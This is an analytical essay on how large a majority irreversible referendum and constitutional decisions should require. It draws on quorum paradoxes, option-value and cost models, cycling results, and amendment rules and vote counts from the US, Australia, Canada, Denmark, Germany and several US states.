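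They go further and call it contradictory to want referendums to be irreversible while thinking supermajorities unnecessary. But a person can consistently believe that a vote should settle a question and that a simple majority is the fairest standard for settling it. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg proposes seeking broad support without a supermajority. *What if the framers got something critical wrong?* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2023) describes her idea of an "acclamatory" consensus, a view that the group is willing to let stand even though a significant minority disagrees. The group would deliberate long and seriously, then hold a simple majority vote whose result the minority could accept.

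Her proposal has a practical weakness when the decision is irreversible. Officials can check whether a vote reached 60% before they act, but they may learn only afterwards whether the minority accepts a 51% result, when it is too late to go back. A supermajority therefore provides evidence of support before officials act, though the evidence is imperfect and deliberation would improve it.

A supermajority is also incomplete evidence of broad support, which can mean several things. Doug Bandow, an American commentator writing about Brexit, distinguishes a supermajority of voters from high turnout and from support that lasts through successive votes. A proposal can have one without the others. The Venice Commission's *Joint opinion on the constitutional and legal framework* records that Serbia amended its constitution in January 2022 with 60.24% in favour on a turnout of 30.65%. That would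 have met a 60% threshold, but the yes voters were only about 18% of the electorate.

### Quorums and the people who stay at home

The Serbian result was valid because a new law had abolished the quorum, as the Venice Commission had recommended. In its current code, revised in 2022, the Commission advises against turnout quorums in all cases. It also advises against approval quorums, except on matters of fundamental constitutional significance, where it accepts either an approval quorum or a supermajority. It says such matters should be exceptional, and gives as examples a change from a federal to a centralised system, a change from a strongly presidential to a parliamentary one, and secession where the constitution allows it. The Commission also accepts double majorities in federal and regional states.

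Suppose 100 people can vote and a proposal fails unless at least 50 do. If the result is 30–19 in favour, only 49 people have voted and the proposal fails. If two more opponents vote, the result is 30–21 and the proposal passes, because their votes raise turnout to 51. *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness* calls this the no-show paradox, a term it takes from 1983 work by Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams.

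If abstention counts as indifference, the turnout quorum breaks May's responsiveness condition as well as neutrality. When two opponents become indifferent, the proposal faces less opposition, yet it goes from winning to losing. An approval quorum of 30 would avoid this.

Turnout quorums can even reduce turnout. *Turnout and quorum in referenda* models a "quorum paradox" in which expected turnout exceeds the required level only if there is no requirement. Opponents who expect to lose the vote may try to keep turnout down instead. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* notes that the 50% quorum in Italy's 2005 referendum on stem cell research gave defenders of the status quo the advantage of being able to win through low turnout. The Venice Commission adds that turnout can fall further when opponents stay out of the campaign, and that officials may be tempted to falsify the figures.

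Its objection to approval quorums is instead that when a proposal wins clearly among those who vote but misses the quorum, its supporters will feel that they have lost their victory without an adequate reason. *Turnout and quorum in referenda* is even more critical and finds the two quorums essentially equivalent. They differ in the 30–19 example, because an extra no vote can never help the proposal under an approval quorum. Opponents might still prefer a quiet campaign under either rule if publicity would bring out more supporters than opponents.

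Qvortrup and Trueblood defend turnout quorums against the Venice Commission's earlier code of 2007, which had no exception for fundamental constitutional matters. The Commission objected that a turnout quorum treats abstentions as no votes. They reply that defeat through low turnout has a different political meaning from defeat by a majority of no votes. It is also reasonable to ask whether a constitutional change has enough active support, and a boycott is relevant to the answer, as in Northern Ireland's 1973 referendum, when almost 99% of the nationalist community refused to vote. Qvortrup and Trueblood think disputes over majorities that miss the threshold are manageable, and less dangerous than an argument after the vote about what counts as a majority.

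That answers the complaint about frustrated majorities better than it answers the no-show paradox. A turnout quorum also measures active support poorly, because with a 50% quorum and a simple majority, just over 25% of the electorate can pass a proposal. An approval quorum measures it directly. Qvortrup and Trueblood's own historical example also supports using an approval quorum. They say that the Nazi regime ended "turnout requirements" for referendums, but the rule they cite had required at least half of registered voters to endorse a constitutional amendment, which is an approval quorum.

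A quorum cannot reveal what absent voters want. *The voter who wasn't there* proves that no voting rule can guarantee a representative result when people may abstain, unless one makes restrictive assumptions about abstainers' preferences. An approval quorum sets a minimum number of yes votes, so it doesn't require guessing those preferences. But it still favours the status quo, which is also the main problem with a supermajority when the status quo cannot last.

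### When doing nothing is final

Anyone who defends a supermajority because a decision is irreversible assumes that a no vote keeps the choice open. If loggers already hold permits, a 60% threshold for stopping them lets 41% of voters make an irreversible decision.

A change to Moldovanu and Rosar's equation shows how much this matters. In the evenly spread case, with the next period counting 90% as much as the present one, the best cutoff for leaving was 76%. The change adds a probability *q* that, after each decision to remain, the chance to leave disappears before the next vote.

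If the chance disappears, the country has no choice left to value. In this evenly spread case, remaining forever is worth the same on average as leaving forever, so there is no other gain or loss to include. The option therefore has value only with probability 1 − *q*, and the equation becomes

Δ = δ(1 − *q*) E[max(0, Δ + ½ − *p*)].

As before, Δ is the option value, δ is the weight of the next period and *p* is the share of winners. The best cutoff is still ½ + Δ.

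| Chance that a no becomes permanent before the next vote | Best cutoff for a permanent yes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 76.0% |
| 25% | 63.7% |
| 50% | 57.4% |
| 75% | 53.2% |
| 100% | 50.0% |

When a no is as final as a yes, option value no longer gives a reason to depart from neutrality. If only a no is final, the argument supports requiring a supermajority for the no instead, and the cutoff for a yes in the same example falls from 76% to 24%. In the forest, a decision to suspend the permits can be reversed next year, but a decision to let the loggers continue cannot. On this reasoning, the loggers should need 76% to continue, as they would have needed to get the permits in the first place.

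The results change if leaving is good or bad on average. Suppose this is the last chance to leave. If the average share of winners in later periods is 52%, the best cutoff is 32%, because at that point the country loses 0.18 per voter in the first period and gains 0.02 in every later one, which also adds up to 0.18 after discounting. If the average is 48%, the best cutoff is 68%. The threshold now depends entirely on whether leaving is expected to do good, which the two sides dispute, and a simple majority avoids building either side's answer into the rule.

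This is a serious difficulty for general supermajority rules, because constitutions usually apply a threshold to a type of decision, such as any amendment, before anyone knows whether action or inaction will be harder to reverse. Przeworski objects that supermajority rules protect the status quo in every area, whatever it is. He can imagine a rule that favours change, such as one that extends intellectual property rights unless two-thirds object, but he knows of no real one. Denmark's rule for ordinary bills comes close, since opponents need the votes of 30% of the electorate to defeat a bill.

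Requiring a large majority for whichever outcome is irreversible would fit the argument better, but someone would have to decide which outcome that is. Each side would have an incentive to claim that the other's choice was permanent. Unionists could say that secession is final, while separatists could say that another generation of emigration will leave too few people to sustain an independent country. A court might settle the question fairly easily for the forest permits, but it would have much more trouble with a forecast about national identity.

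Requiring a wide margin for a decision in either direction does not solve the problem either. Goodin and List (2006) point out in *Special majorities rationalized* that such symmetrical rules remove the conservative bias of ordinary supermajorities but often give no verdict. If the loggers can keep working until there is a verdict, they get their way whenever neither side reaches the threshold.

Sometimes a temporary measure can keep both options open. A simple majority could suspend the permits for a year, with a supermajority required for the permanent decision on logging. Rousseau's rule for urgent matters would apply to the first vote and his rule for grave matters to the second. This works only if a pause is possible and does little lasting harm. If every available choice causes a permanent loss, a supermajority requirement needs another justification.

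### Joining and leaving

The choice of status quo also matters when a country has already made a major change. In an opinion piece collected by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Bandow asks whether a new threshold should protect the present situation or the one that existed before narrow majorities passed earlier changes. Suppose a country joins a union with 51% support and later requires 60% to leave. A 41% minority can then keep it in a union that it could not have joined under the new rule.

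Joining and leaving may not be equally hard to reverse, so they may warrant different thresholds, even though using the same one would seem fair. Leaving the European Union, for example, is much harder to reverse than joining it, so option value supports a higher threshold for leaving. The opposite is true of a federation that forbids secession, because its members cannot undo joining.

If a country needs 60% of the vote to leave, joining also becomes harder to reverse, which strengthens the case for requiring more than a simple majority to join. Voters should at least know the exit rule before they vote on joining. If a country has already joined by a narrow vote, one safeguard is to require 60% support to introduce the 60% exit rule. Otherwise the bare majority that voted to join could adopt the rule and prevent a much larger majority from leaving later.

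## Does any argument fix the number?

A country may accept that an irreversible decision needs a supermajority without knowing whether to require 55%, 60% or 75%. Schwartzberg raises this as an objection in *Counting the Many* (2013). According to Qvortrup and Trueblood, she argues that there may be good reasons to use some supermajority, but that they are not strong enough to favour two-thirds over three-fifths or three-quarters. A group that loses with 58% of the vote can ask why the threshold was not lower, and nobody can justify the exact figure.

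Lawmakers have often chosen a threshold without arguing for the exact number. *Supermajorities in Constitutional Courts* (Rivera León, 2024) studies courts that need more than a simple majority of judges to strike down a law. In 1994 Mexico's President Zedillo proposed requiring nine of eleven judges. The legislature changed this to eight, and neither he nor the legislature gave a reason for the number. Czechoslovakia's lawmakers first wanted to require all seven judges to agree, then worried that one particular judge might vote on partisan lines. They settled on five, though six would have been enough to stop one judge from blocking a decision.

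The legal scholar Eric Posner replies to Schwartzberg that clubs, companies and charities almost everywhere choose supermajority rules without being required to. This does suggest that people find the rules useful, but it doesn't support any particular threshold.

### The cheapest rule

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated the choice of a voting rule as a problem of cost in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes a person choosing a rule without knowing which side they will be on in later votes. Every rule has two costs for that person.

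One is the harm members can expect from decisions they oppose. It is greatest when any single member can act for the whole group. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, anyone in a town can order repairs to their own street at the taxpayers' expense, so the town spends far too much on streets. The expected harm falls as more people have to agree, and it reaches zero at unanimity because everyone can block whatever would hurt them.

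The other cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises slowly at first as the threshold increases, since supporters who need 60 votes out of 100 can replace anyone who asks too much. Near unanimity, they have no one else to turn to, and each remaining member can hold out for most of the gains. Buchanan and Tullock also count the value of agreements that never happen, and think the total might approach infinity in a large group.

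The best rule is the one with the lowest combined cost. *The Rule of Unanimity* argues that this would be unanimity if agreement cost nothing, and *The Costs of Decision-Making* says it would be dictatorship if only the cost of agreement mattered. Between these extremes, they find little reason to prefer 51% to 49%, although a threshold below one half would let two opposing groups both meet it.

Irreversibility raises the first curve, because a bad decision that can't be repealed goes on doing harm. Buchanan and Tullock make a similar point about property and other established rights. People can lose so much when a group rewrites these rights that the curve stays high until the required majority is close to unanimity, and a cautious person will accept no smaller majority.

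They attach no numbers to either curve, but an invented pair shows how the calculation works. Let *s* be the share of people who must agree. Suppose the expected harm is *A*(1 − *s*) and the cost of agreement is *B*/(1 − *s*). The total is lowest at

*s* = 1 − √(*B*/*A*).

If *A* is four times *B*, the best threshold is 50%. If a reversible mistake lasts four years and an irreversible one lasts forever, the permanent harm is about nine times as large for someone who discounts the future by 3% a year. *A* is then 36 times *B*, and the best threshold is 83%.

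But permanence may also raise the second curve. If the benefits of a good proposal would last forever, a holdout has more to bargain for, and failure to agree does more harm. If *B* also rose ninefold, the best threshold would return to 50%. The argument for a higher threshold therefore depends, as option value does, on whether a failed proposal can be brought back.

The theory fits committees better than referendums. One voter among millions cannot hold out for better terms, though a party or a regional government can. Societies split into fixed groups, one of which already has a clear advantage, are among the most likely to vote on secession, but Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance to them.

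### Proposals that defeat one another

The best-known figure, 64%, comes from work on a different problem, which is that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of voters rank three draft constitutions A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so most voters want to replace whichever draft is in force.

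In *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988), the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found conditions under which a modest supermajority prevents such cycles. Picture each proposal as a point in a space with one dimension per issue, perhaps taxation along one axis and immigration along another. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers proposals that lie closer to it. With *n* issues, there is always some proposal that no rival can defeat if a rival needs more than

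1 − (*n*/(*n* + 1))^*n*

of the votes. That is 50% for one issue, 55.6% for two and 57.8% for three. As the number of issues grows, the figure approaches about 63.2%, so a 64% rule is enough for any number of them.

A triangle shows where the 55.6% comes from. Suppose voters' favourite points are spread evenly across it, and the status quo is their average. A line through the average, parallel to the base, cuts off a smaller triangle at the top. Its sides are two-thirds as long as the original's, so it holds 4/9 of the voters. The other 5/9, or 55.6%, would prefer a proposal slightly nearer the base. A simple majority would therefore replace the status quo, but a 56% threshold would keep it. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, later gave broader conditions under which the average voter's favourite cannot lose under a 64% rule.

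The crucial condition is that opinion must not divide into separate camps. The density of voters' favourite points must be concave, which roughly means that voters thin out steadily around a single concentration. The three equal groups above break this condition, and since each draft loses to another by a two-thirds majority, a 64% rule would not stop the cycle. Without any condition on opinion, the threshold must exceed two-thirds for three options and 90% for ten to rule out cycles. Caplin and Nalebuff's figure is least reliable in a country split into hostile camps, which is where option value gives the strongest case for a high threshold.

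Separate votes on connected questions can lead to a similar problem. Imagine a third of a parliament wants to leave a customs union, thinks leaving requires border checks, and accepts them. Another third wants to leave but thinks leaving requires no checks, and opposes them. The last third thinks leaving requires checks, and opposes both leaving and checks. Two-thirds then vote to leave, two-thirds agree that leaving requires checks, and two-thirds vote against checks. Goodin and List report that a threshold above (*s* − 1)/*s* prevents such contradictions among *s* connected questions. The threshold must be above two-thirds for three questions and above seven-eighths for eight.

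The voting procedure can also change the threshold needed. In *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*, Pongou and Tondji (2020) consider legislatures where sponsors can amend or withdraw a proposal before the final vote. If legislators can always rank the options, a simple majority is enough for a stable outcome, however complex the subject. If they are indifferent between some options, the best threshold still rises with complexity. Pongou and Tondji's example of a four-dimensional choice is Brexit, which involved diplomacy, skilled immigration, security and the economy. Caplin and Nalebuff's formula gives 59% for such a choice, but a simple majority could be enough under Pongou and Tondji's procedure.

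None of these figures depends on whether the decision is final, so they would be the same for a tax schedule that parliament revises every year. A referendum with only two options cannot produce a cycle, though "leave" may cover several plans that could defeat one another. A final decision would end such a cycle by locking in whichever plan happened to be ahead. That is a good reason to settle on one plan before the vote, but it doesn't make 64% the right threshold for approving it.

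### A majority that lasts

In 2016, Rogoff called Britain's bar for leaving the European Union absurdly low because only 36% of eligible voters had backed leaving. His test, that a mandate should survive normal electoral swings, gives a threshold once we know how large those swings are.

Suppose support at some later date follows a bell curve around the referendum result, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A 52% result is half a standard deviation above 50%, so there is a 69% chance that a majority still supports the decision at that date. A 60% result is two and a half standard deviations above 50%, which raises the chance to 99%. Reversing the calculation gives the referendum result needed for a chosen level of confidence that a majority will still be in favour.

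| Standard deviation of later support | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 52.6% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| 4 points | 55.1% | 56.6% | 59.3% |
| 8 points | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.6% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the result exactly matched settled opinion. If the referendum took place during an ordinary swing, the result and later support could both differ from settled opinion, in different directions. With two independent swings of 4 points each, the probabilities fall to 64% for the 52% result and 96% for the 60% result.

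Britain's experience suggests that opinion can move much further over longer periods. In 1975, 67% of voters chose to stay in the European Community, but in 2016 only 48% voted to remain in the European Union and 52% voted to leave. European Movement UK cites polls from summer 2026 that put support for rejoining at around 60%, which leaves about 40% opposed, about 12 points below the 2016 Leave vote. If 60% had voted to leave, a shift of the same size would also have erased that majority.

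The comparison is rough because rejoining differs from never having left, and by 2026 people were also judging how their governments had carried out the exit. We can't tell from one country's history how far opinion usually moves after a referendum. Rogoff uses election results as his measure, but these track support for parties rather than views on the question. Choosing a row in the table is therefore largely guesswork. Still, a threshold near 60% seems to protect reasonably well against short-lived swings in opinion but poorly against changes over ten years or more.

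### Rules that would survive a vote on themselves

Another approach is to let the voters choose the threshold and see which choices last. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule "self-stable" if no alternative has enough support to replace it under the rule itself. In California, school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote until Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55% in 2000. The proposition needed only a simple majority and passed with 53.4%, less than either threshold for school bonds.

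In Barberà and Jackson's model, people choose a voting rule when they know how likely each person is to want change, but not what anyone will think of particular proposals. Take a committee of five in which two members support every proposal and the other three each support half of them, independently. Under a simple majority, a proposal needs only one of those three, and each of the three gets their way 62.5% of the time. If a proposal needs four votes out of five, it needs two of the three, and each of them gets their way 75% of the time. The three therefore outvote the other two and raise the threshold to 80%. Lowering it again would take four votes, and only two members want to.

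The 80% rule offsets the two members who always vote yes. If those two always voted no instead, the same rule would block every proposal. The other three would want to lower the threshold but would be one vote short. The rule would be self-stable even though the committee could never change anything.

Barberà and Jackson say they are not ranking constitutions by merit. They prove that in some societies no single rule is self-stable if it must govern both ordinary decisions and changes to itself. If a constitution can have a separate rule for changing the voting rule, a self-stable combination always exists. A natural combination is a simple majority for ordinary decisions and a large enough supermajority for changing that rule, though even a simple majority paired with a two-thirds amendment rule can fail in some societies. But a strict amendment rule can keep almost any threshold in place,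 because if changing the threshold takes unanimity, one satisfied member can preserve it. Self-stability is therefore a reason to object to arrangements like California's, but not a basis for choosing between 60% and 70%.

Messner and Polborn explain in *Voting on Majority Rules* (2004) why voters might choose a supermajority for themselves. They consider reforms that cost money now and bring benefits later. Older people support fewer of these reforms because they have less time to enjoy the benefits. Voters choosing a rule for future votes know they will be older by then, so they want a rule that will suit them at that age.

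Suppose adults' ages run evenly from 20 to 80. A 50-year-old is in the middle today, but in ten years will be 60, with two-thirds of adults younger than that. If younger people are keener on reform, a two-thirds threshold means that a reform passes only when people of about 60 support it. For votes five years away, the same reasoning gives 58%. This may explain why supermajority rules are popular, but it is a weak justification for them, because the rule serves the people who choose it at the expense of younger people who had no say.

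### How large a lead is convincing?

Goodin and List separate two questions that defenders of supermajorities tend to treat as one. Someone who wants an ordinary supermajority rule must justify both favouring the status quo and how strongly the rule favours it. The first justification is hard to avoid. Goodin and List prove that no rule for choosing between two options can give minorities a veto, treat the options alike and also avoid declaring a tie when one side has more votes.

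For the second question they offer a formula based on how likely voters are to be right. If each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong and all of them judge independently, a majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be right. Let *p* be each voter's chance of being right and *c* the confidence that the group wants before it acts. If both answers seemed equally likely before the vote, the winning side needs a lead of more than

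log(1/*c* − 1) / log(1/*p* − 1)

votes. With *p* at 51% and *c* at 95%, the lead must be at least 74 votes. In a committee of 100 people that means 87 to 13. Among the 600,000 people who voted in the opening example of a referendum, it means about 50.01%.

The formula therefore gives the required lead as a number of votes rather than a percentage, and in a national referendum it requires little more than a simple majority. Real voters share newspapers, parties and friends, so their mistakes are correlated, and the stronger the correlation, the larger a convincing lead would have to be. The formula also assumes that the question has a correct answer, but people who disagree about independence because they want different things are not making a mistake that a larger lead could reveal.

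### Can context supply the answer?

To produce a number, each of these derivations needs an estimate of something besides irreversibility, such as the harm from a bad decision, the shape of public opinion or the size of later swings. The option-value formula had the same limitation, and its answer ranged from 59% to 91% depending on the weight given to the next period. People who disagree about a proposal will usually disagree about these estimates too.

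Qvortrup and Trueblood accept that supermajority rules are indeterminate but deny that this defeats the case for them. They would ask whether a particular rule gives everyone equal standing in a particular country. That question can help people choose the type of rule, such as a majority in each language group instead of 60% of all voters, but not whether to set the threshold at 60% or 65%.

Another reply is that many legal cutoffs are rough. Rivera León credits this argument to the legal scholar Evan Caminker and adds the example of the voting age, which is 18 rather than 17 years and ten months. The comparison works if lawmakers set the threshold long before anyone knows which proposal it will affect. But if they set it during a campaign, with polls showing 57% in favour, the comparison fails because choosing between 55% and 60% means choosing the winner.

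Lawmakers can also borrow a threshold from an existing rule. Rivera León suggests that courts striking down laws might use the share of votes already required to amend the constitution. That number would be no easier to derive, but nobody would have picked it to defeat the proposal at hand.

The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue that institutions can adjust a threshold after seeing how it works. Rivera León's comparison of courts shows that this is promising but difficult. Two courts that needed about 86% of their judges to strike down a law, in Ohio and in Peru under President Fujimori, functioned badly. North Dakota's works well at 80%, but an earlier Peruvian court struggled at 67%. How well a court works depends on absences, appointments and politics as well as the percentage.

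This kind of adjustment can correct a threshold that was too high, but it cannot undo irreversible decisions already made under one that was too low. That favours starting with a fairly high threshold, provided that the decision can wait and that lowering the threshold later is not almost impossible.

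## How do constitutions set the bar for their own amendment, and what does the bar do?

When a threshold turns out to be too high, people can lower it only if the rules allow it. For most thresholds in a constitution, those rules are the amendment procedure, which governs changes to the rest of the document and usually to itself.

Drafters can make amendment difficult by requiring a large majority in one body or the agreement of several bodies, and they tend to substitute one method for the other. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, examined 94 democracies. Among countries where only one body has to approve an amendment, 89% require at least a two-thirds majority, compared with 52% of those where three bodies have to approve.

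### Five designs

Article V of the United States Constitution uses both methods. Two-thirds of each house of Congress must propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must ratify it. (Two-thirds of the states can also demand a convention to propose amendments, but this has never happened.) Americans have adopted 27 amendments this way, ten of them together as the Bill of Rights.

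Any thirteen states can therefore block an amendment, however small they are. According to Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments*, Justice Antonin Scalia calculated that less than 2% of the population could block one. The thirteen least populous states had about 4.4% of the population in the 2020 census, so bare majorities in all of them would be roughly 2.2%, close to Scalia's figure. This is an extreme case, since small states rarely all take the same side.

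Australia's section 128 relies more on the number of bodies that must agree. An amendment normally needs the votes of more than half of all the members of each house of parliament, then a double majority in a referendum, meaning a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states. Australians voted on 45 proposals between 1906 and 2023 and approved eight. The latest, in 2023, would have created the Voice, an Indigenous body to advise parliament and government. It won 40% of the vote and lost in every state.

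The double majority accounts for only a small part of Australia's record, because most of the 37 defeated proposals, including the Voice, would also have failed under a simple national majority. Only five won the national vote but fell short in the states. One of them, a 1977 proposal to hold elections for both houses together, had 62% support but carried only three states. A 60% national threshold in place of the double majority would have let that proposal through, but it would have stopped two of the eight successful amendments, which passed with about 54% and 55%.

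Canada's threshold depends on the subject of the amendment. Under the Constitution Act, 1982, most amendments need the approval of the federal parliament and at least seven of the ten provinces, with at least half the population between them. Changes to the monarchy, the composition of the Supreme Court or the amending procedure need all ten provinces. This unanimity requirement defeated the Meech Lake Accord, a package meant to win Quebec's acceptance of the constitution, in 1990. Parts of the accord needed every province's approval, and Manitoba and Newfoundland, which together had about 6% of the population, had not approved it by the deadline.

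In Denmark, two successive parliaments must pass the same constitutional amendment, with an election in between. The amendment then goes to a referendum, where it needs a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the electorate. This approval quorum used to be 45%. In 1939, 92% of those voting approved a new constitution, but it failed because they made up only 44.5% of the electorate. The 1953 constitution, which lowered the quorum to 40%, passed under the old rule with the support of 45.8% of the electorate.

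Germany requires two-thirds of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, to amend its constitution, but no referendum. The large parties can move quickly when they agree, and they have amended the constitution more than 60 times since 1949. However, Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states.

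### Do stricter rules reduce amendment?

How often a constitution is amended doesn't always match how strict its amendment rules appear. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* lists Germany, Australia, Canada and the United States among the constitutions researchers have ranked hardest to amend, yet Germany amends its constitution far more often than the United States or Australia.

Lutz (1994), in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, examined every amendment in the 50 American states since 1776 and then checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. He found that the rate of amendment depended on the difficulty of the procedure and the length of the document. An equation combining the two predicted rates close to the real ones. Length plausibly matters because a long constitution has more details that can go out of date. However, Tsebelis notes that a later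 researcher could not apply Lutz's measure of difficulty to new countries.

Ginsburg and Melton's much larger study, *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), reached the opposite conclusion using data on 790 past and present constitutions. None of their measures of the amendment procedure had a statistically significant effect on how often constitutions were amended, and higher vote thresholds were even associated with more frequent amendment. The better predictor was amendment culture, their term for shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, whatever the issue. They measured it by how often a country had amended its previous constitution.

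A country's attitude toward amendment plausibly matters apart from its formal rules. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (Contiades and Fotiadou, 2016) gives the example of the United Kingdom, where no special procedure protects the constitution but politicians still hold back from changing it. Measuring that attitude by how often a country amended its previous constitution is more doubtful. The United States gets the lowest possible score, zero, because its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended. But the Articles required the consent of every state, and in 1782 Rhode Island's refusal was enough to defeat an amendment that would have let Congress collect import duties, so the score may reflect the old rule rather than an American attitude.

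Tsebelis objects more generally that if strict rules kept amendments rare under both the old constitution and the new one, an effect of the rules will appear as an effect of "culture" in a statistical model that includes the old amendment rate. He also objects that Ginsburg and Melton included dictatorships, whose rulers can ignore the constitution, and that they counted trivial amendments the same as important ones.

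Tsebelis's own index adds up the share of votes required in each elected body that must agree. A simple majority in a single-chamber parliament followed by a referendum scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Greece requires the approval of two successive parliaments, one by three-fifths and the other by a simple majority, and scores 1.1. Two chambers with the same party balance count as one body, and they count for more as their party balances diverge. Tsebelis also adds or subtracts 0.01 for details such as quorums and delays. Germany scores about 0.86, just below the average of 0.88, so experts disagree about whether its rule is strict.

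In the 94 democracies, stricter rules were associated with fewer amendments. The average country amended its constitution about once every four years. When the index was one standard deviation higher, amendment frequency was about a third of a standard deviation lower (coefficient −0.335, p = 0.0003). Tsebelis estimates that adding a referendum requirement would roughly halve the rate of amendment.

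That effect is real but moderate. In a model with only one explanatory variable, squaring the standardised coefficient gives the share of the variation it explains, which here is about 11%. Tsebelis expects the rules to explain only part of the variation, because a strict rule makes amendments rare while a lenient rule only permits them. Countries with lenient rules should therefore differ more from one another in how often they amend. The data fit this pattern, and fit it more closely when he considers only the amendments that country experts rated as important.

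Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, tested culture differently, using survey-based indices of national values and up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries. They found that Ginsburg and Melton's measure of culture, the previous constitution's amendment rate, was not robust. Culture may still matter, but that rate is poor evidence for it. Jackson (2015), in *The (Myth of Un)amendability of the US Constitution*, suggests that Americans amend so little partly because many oppose amendment on principle.

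Tsebelis has the stronger case on whether the rules matter in democracies. But his comparison cannot show how much of the effect comes from the rules, because a country that is wary of change may both choose a strict rule and propose few amendments. A constitution also doesn't need a strict rule to last. Of the nine he lists that have lasted more than a century, six, including those of Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands, score below 0.9, and three score above 1.1.

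### Florida's 60% rule

Florida gives more direct evidence, because its vote counts show which proposals would have passed under a simple majority. In November 2024, all six constitutional amendments on its ballot won a majority, but four fell short of the 60% needed to pass. Three of the four were amendments to protect abortion rights (57%), legalise recreational marijuana (56%) and introduce partisan school board elections (55%).

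The fourth, which got just over 50% in 2024, would have repealed a provision for public funding of election campaigns that Floridians had voted into the constitution in 1998. An earlier attempt to repeal it, in 2010, got 52%. Both failed because Florida requires 60% to repeal a provision as well as to adopt one.

Most amendment rules require the same supermajority to repeal a provision as to adopt it. Under a 60% rule, a provision that enters the constitution with 60% support stays until support falls to 40%, and under a two-thirds rule, it stays until support falls to one-third. The United States adopted Prohibition, its ban on alcohol, by the Eighteenth Amendment in 1919 and repealed it by the Twenty-first in 1933, but the repeal again needed two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

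The argument from option value applies only to decisions that are hard to reverse. A constitutional amendment is hard to reverse because the threshold for repeal is high, and that difficulty then seems to justify a high threshold for adoption. This reasoning is circular, so entrenchment needs some other justification.

Tsebelis gives the usual reason for making constitutions hard to amend, which is that rights and the rules of political competition need to stay constant so that everyone knows what to expect. France, where ordinary legislation sets the electoral system, switched to proportional representation in 1985 and back again in 1986. Greece discourages such manoeuvres with a delay. A new electoral law applies at the next election if two-thirds of parliament supports it. A simple majority can also change the system, but the change applies only from the election after next, so the majority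 cannot benefit immediately.

A variation on Moldovanu and Rosar's model gives a rough idea of what entrenchment costs when nothing else makes a policy irreversible. Suppose the share of people who gain from the policy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 in each period, and both adoption and repeal require a share *T* of the vote. The policy is certain to be in force when at least *T* of the voters are winners, which happens with probability 1 − *T*. The average gain per voter is then *T*/2. When the share of winners is below 1 − *T*, the policy is not in force. In between, the previous decision stands, and the gains and losses cancel out on average. Compared with never adopting the policy, voters therefore gain

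*T*(1 − *T*)/2

in each period.

| Threshold for both adoption and repeal | Average gain per period | Share of the simple-majority gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.120 | 4% |
| Two-thirds | 0.111 | 11% |
| Three-quarters | 0.094 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.045 | 64% |

The exact figures depend on the assumption that support starts afresh in each period. Based on these figures, mistakenly applying a 60% rule to a reversible decision seems to do little harm, but applying a 90% rule seems to do a great deal.

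A threshold that applies only to the irreversible option avoids this problem, because it doesn't protect its own results. Under a similar rule in Colorado, constitutional amendments have needed 55% of the vote since 2016, but those that only repeal an existing provision need just a simple majority.

Colorado's rule makes adding a provision harder than removing one, even when removal is the riskier step. New York's constitution, for example, has required since 1894 that the state's forest preserve remain "forever" wild. Under Colorado's rule, adding such a protection would take 55% of the vote and removing it would take a simple majority, although only the removal could lead to irreversible damage.

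### What majority can raise the bar?

Florida adopted its 60% rule in 2006 with 57.8% of the vote, less than the rule itself requires. American states have often voted on proposals to raise the threshold for amendments, and in each of the votes below a simple majority was enough to adopt the higher threshold.

| State and year | Proposed requirement | Yes vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2006 | 60% for constitutional amendments | 57.8% | Passed |
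| Colorado, 2016 | 55% for constitutional amendments, except repeals | about 56% | Passed |
| South Dakota, 2018 | 55% for constitutional amendments | 46% | Failed |
| South Dakota, 2022 | 60% for measures with large tax or spending increases | 33% | Failed |
| Arizona, 2022 | 60% for tax measures | 50.7% | Passed |
| Ohio, 2023 | 60% for constitutional amendments | 43% | Failed |
| Missouri, August 2026 | A majority in all eight congressional districts for citizen initiatives | 19.7% | Failed |
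| North Dakota, November 2026 | 60% for constitutional amendments | 44% | Failed |
| South Dakota, November 2026 | 60% for constitutional amendments | 42% | Failed |

None of the rules requiring a 60% vote was itself approved by 60% of voters. Arizona's, which applies to later tax measures, fell furthest short, with support from barely half.

The 2026 proposals all failed. North Dakotans rejected theirs by about 56% to 44%, according to unofficial results in KFGO's *Voters reject higher bar to amend North Dakota's constitution* (2026). In South Dakota, Republican attempts to raise the threshold failed for the third time in eight years, according to Heidelberger (2026) in *Voters Nix Two Legislative Attacks on Direct Democracy*. The change would have had a large effect there, since DeCock (2026), in *Did any SD ballot issue pass by 60% in past 5 years?*, found that none of the measures voters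 approved in those five years reached 60%.

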